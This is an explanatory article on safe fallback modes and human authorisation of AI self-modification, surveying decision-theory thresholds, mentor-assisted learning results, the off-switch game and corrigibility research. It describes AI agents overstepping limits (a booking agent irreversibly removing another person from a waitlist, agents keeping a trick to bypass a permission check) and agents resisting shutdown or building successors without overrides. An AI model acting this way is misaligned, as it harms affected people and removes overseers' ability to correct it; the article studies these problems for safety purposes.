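# Safe defaults under uncertainty and human authorisation of self-modification in AI systems

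## What do "safer mode" and "self-modification" mean here?

Safe defaults under uncertainty and human authorisation of self-modification are two proposed rules for AI systems that act with little supervision. They matter most for agents, which are programs that use a trained model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files, sending messages or operating other software, often for long stretches with nobody checking each step.

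- The fallback rule: an AI system that is unsure of the facts, its instructions or its authority should switch to a more restricted way of operating.
- The authorisation rule: an AI system should not change its own weights, code, memory, permissions or successors unless a person has explicitly authorised the change.

Someone could accept either rule without the other. The fallback rule applies only when a system is in doubt, so a system with good grounds for confidence may carry on. The authorisation rule still requires that system to wait for approval before adding new code to itself, even if it is certain, and correct, that the code would serve its users better. The fallback rule also applies to models that cannot change themselves, such as one that is unsure which invoice to pay.

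Safe defaults and human authorisation of self-modification both keep a decision with people when the system's own judgement may be at fault. An agent that has misread its instructions will usually check its plan against the same misreading and find nothing wrong. Similarly, an agent that proposes to rewrite itself relies on its present judgement to decide that the new version is better, so if that judgement is poor, it may mistake a harmful change for an improvement.

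Both rules are narrower than corrigibility, which is a system's disposition to let authorised people stop, correct or change it. An agent could switch to a safer mode whenever it was unsure, never change its own code, and still evade a person's attempt to shut it down.

### Operational modes

Suppose a company has an agent that looks after its customer database, and an employee asks it to clean up the old accounts. The agent's response depends on its operational mode, the set of limits on what it may do at that time.

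| Operational mode | What the agent may do about the old accounts |
|---|---|
| Full action | Read, edit, merge and delete records, and email the customers |
| Reversible action | Mark accounts inactive, or move them to an archive from which staff can restore them |
| Read only | Search the records, count the old accounts and draft a plan |
| Ask | Put a question to a person and wait for the answer before changing anything |
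| Stop | Nothing, until a person restarts it |

Deferral means handing a decision to a person and waiting for the answer. An agent can combine it with other modes, for example by continuing to read while it waits. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost. Sending an email to ten thousand customers is clearly irreversible. Staff may be able to restore deleted records from a backup, but if that takes the billing system offline for a day, the company could reasonably treat the deletion as irreversible too.

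A safe mode is a restricted operational mode that someone has chosen in advance because they expect its worst outcomes to be tolerable. Switching into it is called a fallback, and the condition that causes the switch is called a trigger. The company's engineers might decide that whenever a request would delete more than a hundred records, the agent must switch to read-only mode and ask the database manager a question. The size of the request triggers the switch, whether or not the agent has any doubt. The most restricted mode is not always the safe one, because an agent that stops halfway through moving records may leave some customers in neither the old table nor the new one.

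The idea of a safer mode comes partly from computer security. In 1965 E. Glaser suggested that a computer should refuse access unless someone has granted it, and by 1975 security designers called this principle "fail-safe defaults". If a designer lists who may open a file and forgets somebody, that person complains and the designer fixes the list. But if the list names only those who may not open the file, an intruder missing from it can get in, and normal use won't reveal the mistake. The errors that remain when a system refuses access by default are therefore mostly harmless.

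Fail-safe defaults apply when permission is missing. They don't cover a system that changes its behaviour when something seems wrong, as spacecraft do. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the general-purpose safe mode on most craft of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA centre for planetary missions. When onboard software detects a serious fault, the spacecraft powers off nonessential equipment, turns to an attitude that keeps its temperature safe, sets up radio links through a low-gain antenna and ends the command sequence it was running. Engineers on the ground then work out what went wrong and return the craft to normal operation. They need time to do this, because a signal from Cassini, in orbit around Saturn, took well over an hour to reach Earth. NASA's published design rules therefore call for a state that the craft can sustain on its own, typically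 for 14 days, while still accepting commands. Safe mode in this sense is very different from switching off, because nobody could help a spacecraft that had shut down its receiver.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

Many spacecraft faults show up in a measurement. Morgan explains that an onboard monitor compares a reading with a preset value and requests a response when the reading is out of bounds, in some designs only after several such readings in a row. The database agent, however, can be unsure in ways that no sensor registers, and the remedy depends on the kind of uncertainty.

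An agent may be unsure of the facts, such as whether "J. Alvarez" and "Jorge Alvarez" are the same customer. Reading more may settle the matter, and the agent can do that in read-only mode without risk to the records.

The AI system may be unsure what the employee wants. "Clean up" could mean delete, archive or merge, and "old" could mean two years or ten. The answer isn't in the database, but the employee knows it or can decide on the spot, so the natural response is to ask.

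The agent may be unsure whether the action is permitted. It may be quite sure that the employee wants the accounts deleted, while the company's retention policy forbids deletion or the employee has no authority over that table. Asking the employee again would not help, because the agent needs a decision from somebody entitled to make it. A record of past approval helps only if it is accurate. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points to a benchmark called EAL-Bench, which links false memories of permission to unauthorised actions.

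Finally, there is uncertainty about the system's own reliability. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it reports 95% confidence in each pair of records it matches, about 95 of every 100 such pairs should be correct. If only 70 are, its confidence may also be a poor guide to its other decisions, including when to ask for help.

More thinking by the same system is unlikely to resolve this last kind. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites experiments, reported by Huang and colleagues in 2024, in which language models without outside feedback could not correct their own reasoning errors and often did worse after revising their answers. Later models may well do better, but a system that relies on its own judgement to assess that judgement still needs an outside check, such as a test, a set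 of known answers or a person.

### What self-modification can touch

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model such as a language model, inside a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The scaffold, which some engineers call a harness, assembles what the model reads, selects actions and enforces limits. In the database agent, the ability to read English and write queries is in the weights, while the scaffold contains the standing instruction never to email customers without approval, the notes from last week's session and the connection to the database. Changing the scaffold produces, for practical purposes, a different agent, even if the weights stay the same.

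Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own weights, scaffold or permissions, or to the successor that will replace it. The database agent could do this in a number of places:

- Memory: it saves a note that deletions in this table need no review.
- Prompts: it rewrites its standing instructions.
- Tools and code: it adds a script that skips a slow check, or edits the control loop that runs it.
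- Permissions: it gives its own account the right to delete.
- Weights: it starts a training run on itself.
- Training data: it writes or selects the examples from which its next version will learn.
- Successors: it designs, trains or chooses the model that will take over its job.

The last two do not change the running system. They belong on the list because an agent that could not change its own weights, but could decide what its replacement learned, would have most of the same influence once the replacement was in use. Ren and colleagues note that changes to the scaffold, at the other end of the list, are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights.

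Even a small note in an agent's memory may matter. Gong and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that find the same trick for getting round a permission check. One uses the trick and retains nothing. The other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score for finishing the task and uses the trick again in later work, and a model trained on that work may learn it too. Both agents made the same original mistake, but only the second modified itself, because it kept the trick for later use.

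Their formal description also helps to show where authorisation applies. They write the lasting state of a system as S = (B, A, θ), where B is the computing environment it runs on, A is its stored items, such as memories, skills, tools and workflows, and θ is the model's weights. In each round, an updater generates candidate changes, an evaluator guides the choice among them, and a final step commits the chosen change, turning the current S into the next one. Drafting a change or testing it on a copy does not alter S.

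A gate is a step that accepts or rejects a proposed change before it takes effect, and it belongs just before the change is committed. An automatic test can serve as a gate, but explicit authorisation requires prior approval, by a person entitled to give it, of an identified change or a stated class of changes. Requiring separate approval for every change would be unworkable, since even remembering a user's preferred date format counts as self-modification under the definition used here.

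### Modification, improvement and recursion

A system can modify itself without improving. Zhang and colleagues use a classification that Yampolskiy published in 2015, whose lowest level includes the polymorphic virus, a program that alters its own code without necessarily performing any better. Self-improvement is a change that raises performance by some measure, even if only temporarily. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) contrasts a model that rereads its draft and fixes an error with an agent that rewrites its own codebase. Researchers call both "self-improving", but only the agent has changed itself, so the authorisation rule does not restrict the model that corrects its draft.

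Recursive self-improvement is harder to define, because researchers use the term in stricter and looser ways. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts a system as recursively self-improving if a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) defines the term similarly, limiting it to cases that involve revision of the improver itself. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which the system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised version in later work and later improvement. Many current agents would meet this looser definition, but almost none meet the stricter ones, and Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve.

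The authorisation rule avoids this dispute by applying to modification, the broadest of the three terms. It is therefore broader than the red line that scientists drew in Beijing in 2024, which concerns systems that copy or improve themselves. The extra breadth seems right, because an agent that gives itself permission to delete records has not improved itself, but a company would want to know about that change before it happened.

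These ideas predate language models. Turing (1947) imagined a machine whose instruction tables (its program) could modify themselves when good reason arose. He described it in a talk to the London Mathematical Society, *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, which a later collection prints as *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*. After some time the tables might have "altered out of all recognition" yet still give the desired results, more efficiently than before and in a way nobody had foreseen. Turing welcomed this, comparing the machine to a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more by his own work.

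In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) placed the change in a machine's successors rather than in the machine itself. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and declined to guess what principles they would use. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes his argument in full. A machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines, so it can design better machines, which can design better ones still. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough "to tell us how to keep it under control".

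Working programs were more modest. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could generate, modify and test its own problem-solving rules. As Ren and colleagues recount, its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. Researchers have since built agents that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rely largely on a benchmark score instead of a user to judge which changes are useful.

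## Why should an uncertain system fall back instead of acting on its best guess?

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man who used an AI agent to book gym classes. He was Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, who had described the episode himself earlier in the year, according to The Indian Express (2026). Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked the agent whether he could move up. The agent removed the member who was first in line, which Bird had not asked it to do. When he told the agent to reverse the change, it could not, and replied, "Bad news, I can't add them back," according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*.

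Bird's question was ambiguous. He may have wanted to know whether moving up was possible, or wanted the agent to do it by any permitted means. Neither reading clearly covers taking away somebody else's place, but the agent took away a stranger's to move him up by one. It could have stayed in read-only mode and told him what moving up would involve, and at worst he would have remained fourth for a little longer.

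Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), responded by advising people to limit agents to low-risk tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions. Nothing in the published accounts shows that the agent had any doubt, so a trigger that responds only to low confidence might have let it cancel the other person's booking. A trigger for irreversible actions would have been more likely to stop it, if something in the scaffold marked cancelling another person's booking as irreversible.

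### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose an agent is considering a single action. If the action is right, it brings a gain G. If it is wrong, it brings a loss L. Falling back costs c, which covers the delay, the time of whoever has to answer and any harm that the safe mode itself does. Let p be the probability that the action is right. On average, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L and falling back is worth −c, so acting is better when

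pG − (1 − p)L > −c

Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold rule:

p > (L − c)/(G + L)

Suppose a right action gains G = 1, a wrong one loses L = 99, and falling back loses nothing. The threshold for acting is then 99%. An agent that is 95% sure should fall back, even though its guess is very likely right. If it acted in 100 such cases, it would expect to gain 1 in 95 of them and lose 99 in the other 5, an average loss of 4 per action.

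If the agent instead loses 10 by falling back, the threshold drops to 0.89, and the same agent should act, because losing 4 on average is better than losing 10 for certain. An agent should therefore accept more risk when it loses more by falling back. The table gives the confidence an agent needs for other values of L and c, with G fixed at 1.

| Loss if wrong (L) | Fallback is free (c = 0) | c = 1 | c = 10 |
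|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | Act at any confidence |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Act at any confidence |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.989 |

Suppose a right guess gains as much as a wrong one loses, and falling back loses nothing. The system should then act if its guess is more than 50% likely to be right, and acting on the best guess is a good policy. It becomes a bad policy as the possible loss grows relative to the gain. If falling back does more harm than the worst mistake would, the system has no reason to fall back.

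Pattern recognition has a similar rule. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed machines that classify inputs, such as printed characters, and can decline to classify doubtful ones, which is now known as the reject option. If a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of t, the machine should reject whenever the probability of its best answer is below 1 − t. The threshold rule gives the same result with G = 0, L = 1 and c = t. With t = 0.1, the machine should answer only when its best answer has a probability above 90%. Requiring a higher probability reduces errors but leaves more rejected characters for a clerk to read.

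Chow's cost t is fixed, but what an agent gets from deferral depends on the person who answers. Suppose that person is right with probability q and that asking costs k. Deferral is then worth qG − (1 − q)L − k, and the agent should act on its own guess only if

p > q − k/(G + L)

The argument for deferral depends on how reliable the human reviewer is. With G + L = 100 and k = 1, the threshold for acting without asking is 0.989 if the reviewer is right 99.9% of the time. It falls to 0.89 for a hurried reviewer who is right 90% of the time, and an agent that is actually right in 95% of cases would then do better not to ask.

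### What is waiting worth?

The threshold rule assumes that the agent must decide once and for all, using only the information it has now. Often it could wait and learn more. An agent that waits can still delete the old accounts if it learns that the company wants them gone, but an agent that has already deleted them cannot undo the deletion if it learns that the company wanted to keep them. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

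Waiting can be better than acting even when the agent is sure enough to pass the threshold. Suppose G is still 1, L is still 99, and the agent is right with probability 0.995. Acting now is worth 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.5 on average, so the agent would act if the only alternative were to do nothing. But suppose the database manager will settle the matter by replying within an hour, and the delay reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1. If the agent waits and acts only if the reply is yes, the expected value is 0.995 − 0.1 = 0.895. This is higher because waiting keeps almost all of the gain and removes the risk of the loss.

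More generally, waiting is better when r(1 − p)L is greater than the loss from the delay, where r is the chance that the new information would reveal a mistake if there is one. In the example, r was 1. Suppose instead that the manager approves nearly everything without reading it, so r is only 0.1. The expected benefit of waiting then falls to about 0.05, which is less than the loss from the delay, so the agent should go ahead.

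Waiting for more information helps only if information is coming that could change the decision. It has little value when an action is easy to undo, since the agent can learn by acting and reverse the action if it was wrong. For example, marking an account inactive and seeing whether anyone complains is a reasonable way to find out whether anyone needs it. Delay can also be irreversible, as when a gym class fills up, a disk runs out of space during a backup, or an intruder copies more files every minute. In these cases waiting removes an option instead of preserving one, and the agent has to compare two permanent outcomes.

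### Learning from a mentor

An agent working alone may have no safe way to get the information it needs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it cannot undo the result. Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error. That assumption works for a board game, but not for a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

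The alternative is to let the agent consult a mentor, meaning a person or a trusted program that can demonstrate what to do in the current situation. Several theoretical results show that an agent can stay about as safe as its mentor while asking less and less often. The results differ in how the agent recognises when to ask.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, studied an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to a large collection of possible world models and updates them as evidence comes in. A setting β controls its pessimism. At β = 0.95, the agent takes its most probable models until together they hold more than 95% of the probability. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward across those models and chooses the plan for which this is highest. It defers to a mentor when the mentor's way of acting looks sufficiently better,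 or when the lowest expected reward is zero for every available plan.

This agent is cautious because some of its models predict bad outcomes after events that have never happened, such as the loss of an entire customer database. One model matches the real world exactly until that loss occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. The agent cannot rule this model out beforehand, because no observation before the loss can distinguish it from the true model. If β is close enough to 1, the model stays in the set that the agent considers, so every plan that would cause the loss has a worst case of zero, and the agent picks another plan or defers.

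Cohen and Hutter prove that designers can in this way make the probability that the agent will never be the first to cause a given event as high as they like. The result covers a broad class of events that a computer can recognise with limited time and memory. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance, and the mentor doesn't have to spot the danger in the agent's plans. The mentor need only avoid causing the event when acting in the agent's place. The agent also does more than imitate the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice as much reward as the other, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

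Over time the agent does at least as well as the mentor and its probability of asking falls to zero, although Cohen and Hutter don't give a rate for this. The result depends on the true world being among the agent's models and on the mentor being safe. The agent may also need to be extremely pessimistic, with β very close to 1. This is because the bound on the chance of failure is 1 − β divided by a number that shrinks with the initial probability of the true model, and an agent that considers a vast range of models will give each one very little probability. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period of mentor-led actions would ease this problem. The agent is computable in practice only when its models are very simple.

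Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, dropped the collection of world models. Their agent meets a sequence of T situations and in each either acts or asks the mentor. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm, and the agent tries to make the product of these probabilities nearly as high as the mentor's. It never sees the probabilities, so it gets information only by asking.

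Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one region gives no information about the others. An agent that seldom asks will spend most of its time in regions where it has never had an answer and has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks add up.

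The outlook improves if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough for an algorithm to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. The agent then predicts what the mentor would probably do and looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor did exactly that. If the nearest one is too different, it asks the mentor. The agent rarely predicts wrongly, and when it does, the similarity check limits the harm. As T grows, both the agent's extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, and the share of situations in which it asks go to zero.

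This requires what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor would take in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. Their example is a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar cancer risks. The agent needs a measure of similarity that reflects risk, which an obvious measure can fail to do. For example, two database commands may differ by a single character, and one of them may delete every record.

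The agent asks questions less often over time, but the decline is slow. Over T situations, the total number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an agent facing a million situations would ask about 100,000 questions if n were 1 and about 720,000 if n were 10. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues improves the rate to about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), or about 530,000 questions when n is 10. It also extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor in a world where errors are permanent and nobody resets the agent. But real tasks may need far more than ten dimensions, so the agent could take a very long time to become self-sufficient.

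*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a different method. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is very large. After long experience of good rewards, it expects more of the same in familiar circumstances. In a new situation it cannot exclude −L, and it has little to gain from the risk because it is already doing well. A mentor takes over for a step whenever the agent's predicted value drops to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from their actions without exploring by itself.

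The takeover point fits the threshold rule. If the agent gives probability 1 − p to the worst outcome, its predicted value is at most p − (1 − p)L. This bound falls to −1 when p = (L − 1)/(L + 1), which is the rule's threshold for G = 1 and c = 1. With L = 99, the agent hands over by the time p, its estimated chance of avoiding the worst outcome, falls to 0.98.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor almost all of the time. It will also never be the first to bring about a given event if L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. The number of exploratory steps grows as T^(2/3) log T, and the expected number of takeovers for safety stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs. As before, the mentors must be safe and the true world must be among those the agent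 considers possible.

Each extra bit in K doubles the L that the guarantee requires, and the limit on safety takeovers rises in proportion to L. Protection against events that are complicated to describe could therefore require a very high limit on takeovers. The agent also cannot be computed exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are needed to find out whether an approximation can balance safety and performance well enough for real tasks.

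For today's language-model agents, these theorems are best read as proofs that a system can ask for help whenever it is in unfamiliar territory and still become good at its job without having to ask indefinitely. But their guarantees are all relative to the mentor's performance, so they are worth little if the mentor is careless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell conclude that if no mentor is almost always safe for some high-stakes application, it may be better to avoid that application.

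### Isn't maximising expected value enough?

Someone might accept this argument and still think a fallback rule is unnecessary, because the threshold rule is itself an expected-value calculation. A system that already maximises expected value, and can choose to ask or wait, will do so whenever that has the highest expected value. A separate rule would then be redundant when it agrees with the calculation and harmful when it makes the system stop even though acting would be better.

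This is correct if the numbers in the calculation are correct. But the probabilities may be wrong, and when the possible loss is large, even small errors matter. Suppose an agent with G = 1 and L = 99 reports 99.5% confidence in a class of actions but is right 95% of the time. It calculates that each action gains 0.5 on average, when each actually loses 4 on average. An agent designed to maximise expected value would therefore act, although doing nothing would be much better.

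The agent's values may also be wrong. The agent could be perfectly calibrated at 95% but count the loss from a mistake as 9 when the company would count it as 99. It would again expect to gain 0.5 per action, and the company would again lose 4 on average. Better calibration would not help here. It also would not help a booking agent that attached no value to the places of people other than its user, because that agent could predict the consequences of removing someone perfectly and still see no reason not to do it.

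Ebtekar and Cohen see the greatest danger in novel situations, where an agent may have the wrong model of the world or follow a reward signal that no longer matches what its designers wanted. Searching for the best option tends to make both problems worse, because an agent that compares many plans and picks the one with the highest estimated value will disproportionately pick plans whose value it has overestimated.

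Experience may not correct these errors either. An agent that makes thousands of small, recoverable decisions can compare its confidence with the results. It has no such record for catastrophes because, as Plaut and colleagues observe, nobody sees the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one has happened. Even if each action carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, the chance of taking a thousand actions without one is about 37%.

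A defender of expected value can answer that a well-designed agent would treat its own probabilities and values as uncertain, and so would defer more often. The off-switch game, a model of an agent deciding whether to let a person turn it off, develops this idea for uncertainty about values. But how much the agent defers depends on its own estimate of how unreliable it is, and if that estimate is too low, it will defer too little.

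A fallback rule set by engineers doesn't depend on that estimate. For example, a rule that an agent must ask before deleting more than a hundred records leaves the judgement about L to the engineers instead of the agent. The engineers may misjudge it too, but as with fail-safe defaults, an error on the strict side is usually easier to notice and correct.

Strict fallback rules have drawbacks. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments, published by Gaskett in 2003, in which a learner's pessimism did more harm than good because it always planned for the worst case. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent cannot tell good novelties from bad ones, so it may never reach outcomes that require it to outperform all its mentors. A company that wants an agent to find new ways of doing things will miss some of them if it uses this kind of rule.

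The objection is therefore strongest for familiar, easily reversed actions where the agent has a long record of accurate estimates, because a separate fallback rule adds little there except delay. The objection is weakest for irreversible actions in new circumstances, especially those that affect people whose interests the agent may not have considered.

A system can also combine expected-value maximisation with a fallback rule. The Golden Handcuffs agent maximises expected value at nearly every step, but an override hands control to a mentor when the estimate drops too low. However, Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent might get round this by creating a successor that has no override. A mentor who then took control of the original could be powerless to stop the successor.

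## Will a system that pursues a goal let people stop or correct it?

An override like the one in the Golden Handcuffs agent protects people only as long as the agent leaves it in place, and an agent that pursues a goal can have a direct reason to interfere with its controls. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a summary by Stuart Russell, a co-author: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose the database agent's only goal is to remove duplicate records. If the manager shuts it down at noon, it will remove none that afternoon. A plan that keeps the agent running therefore serves that goal better than one that lets the manager stop it, even though nobody programmed the agent to value its own survival.

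*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an agent has this reason to resist being stopped or corrected only when it needs time to reach its goal, treats the goal as settled, and gives people no credit for catching its mistakes. A benevolent goal does not remove the reason. An agent that correctly aimed at human welfare would not want to destroy the people it served, but it might still make them less likely to overrule it, for instance by influencing them or becoming indispensable. The strength of the reason is unclear. Clark cites Gallow, who argues that an agent with randomly selected desires has no better than even odds of acting to promote its own survival. Clark accepts that identifying an incentive to resist correction doesn't predict what an agent will do.

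### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what happens when a machine tries to serve a person's goal without being sure what that goal is. In their game, the machine has an action in mind that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the machine has only probabilities for it. It has three choices:

- Act at once and bypass the person, which is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
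- Defer, by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it (worth U) or switch the machine off (worth 0).

A person who makes no errors allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferral yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Its average value is E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the machine's probabilities. Without asking, the machine can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching off, so the best it can do is max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is never below U and never below 0, its average cannot be below either alternative:

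E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The machine does strictly better by deferring whenever it thinks U could be either positive or negative. It also has no reason to switch itself off, because the person will do that if the action is bad.

For example, suppose the manager wants the old accounts deleted with probability 0.8. Deleting them is worth +10 if she wants them gone and −30 if she wants them kept. Acting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a manager who makes no errors is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, since she allows the deletion if she wants it and stops it if she doesn't.

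If the manager errs at rate e, sometimes stopping a good deletion or allowing a bad one, deferral is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e, or 8 − 14e. This is more than the 2 expected from deleting without deferring as long as e is below about 0.43, so the agent should defer even to a manager who is wrong in four cases out of ten. The error rate at which deferral is still better falls as the agent becomes more confident that the deletion is good.

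| Probability that she wants the deletion | Acting | Deferral, no errors | Deferral, e = 0.1 | Deferral beats acting if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 8 | 6.6 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 9 | 7.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 8.76 | 0.058 |
| 0.999 | 9.96 | 9.99 | 8.99 | 0.003 |

When the agent is 98% sure that a deletion is good and the manager errs one time in ten, acting is worth 9.2 and deferring 8.76, so the agent no longer has a reason to defer. The manager is as reliable as before, but the agent now expects her to block more good deletions than bad ones. If its 98% is accurate, bypassing her serves her better on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

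A constant error rate is a simplification. In the paper's model, the person errs less often when more is at stake, allowing the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means the person errs more often. With β = 10, the manager would stop the good deletion 27% of the time but allow the bad one only 5% of the time. Deferral would be worth about 5.6 at a probability of 0.8 and 7.1 at 0.98, so the agent would still defer in the first case and act in the second.

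When the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferral over the better alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is zero if her decisions don't depend on U, in which case they give the machine no information about it. The machine has more reason to defer when it is very uncertain and the person's choices track the value of the action.

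Making a machine as uncertain as possible trades usefulness for safety. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Beyond that point, more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about U only by letting the person decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then choose for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response by Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research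 Institute (MIRI), to Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

Arbital describes an agent that considers three goals equally likely to be the right one. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers move towards the shutdown button and concludes that the first goal is wrong. It now considers the other two equally likely. To add some numbers, suppose a compromise between them would be worth 4, while people, who know which goal is right, would achieve 6 after shutting the agent down. The agent should then let them shut it down. But it may be able to avoid shutdown, learn the right goal by watching people, and pursue that goal more effectively than they could, for a value of 9. If so, it has a reason to resist while it is still uncertain, because it expects to learn more later.

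If designers tried to prevent this by making the agent believe that it has nothing more to learn from people, they would remove its reason to defer to them. The agent was willing to shut down only because it expected people's behaviour to reflect the right goal, and it can learn from any behaviour that does.

The objection would matter little if the agent's learning always ended at the right goal. Arbital accepts that people could then let the agent learn and improve itself. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can specify a range of possible goals, and a way of learning among them, that reliably leads to what people want. If the range leaves out the right goal, the agent may become confident in a wrong one and stop deferring when people most need to correct it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with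 paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Once it knows the colour, it would treat objections to the paperclips themselves as irrelevant.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can have the same effect. In its example, a machine learns what a person values from her recommendations. It can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, the machine's reward function contains a sign error, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the person can gain in the rest.

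Adding a shutdown option does not help if the faulty machine decides for itself whether to obey. Carey then hard-codes obedience, so the person can recommend the safe action and press the button if the machine ignores her. This raises the average to 0.9. But if the machine has a route that prevents anyone from pressing the button, the faulty machine takes it, and the average becomes negative again.

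Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that works even if engineers have made large mistakes elsewhere. Ideally, they should be able to verify its code. A similar argument supports a fallback rule that does not rely on the agent's own estimates. The agent must still have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks such an agent is feasible but does not construct one.

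### Corrigibility as a separate requirement

If uncertainty about goals can't guarantee that an agent will accept correction, designers could make acceptance a requirement of its own. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to do this for an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function, meaning a formula that scores outcomes, that would meet five conditions:

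- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to do so.
- It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down does not work. If the reward is too small, the agent gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If it is too large, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by alarming them.

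Soares and colleagues therefore examined utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's that adjusts the reward to make the two outcomes equal. Let N be the agent's score for its normal goal and S its score for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives N. If somebody does, it receives

S + E[N | no press] − E[S | press]

The added terms make up for the normal work the agent loses and cancel what it would expect to gain from shutting down. Whatever the agent does beforehand, the expected value is then the same whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. The agent will shut down on command, and it won't give up any of its normal goal just to make a press more or less likely.

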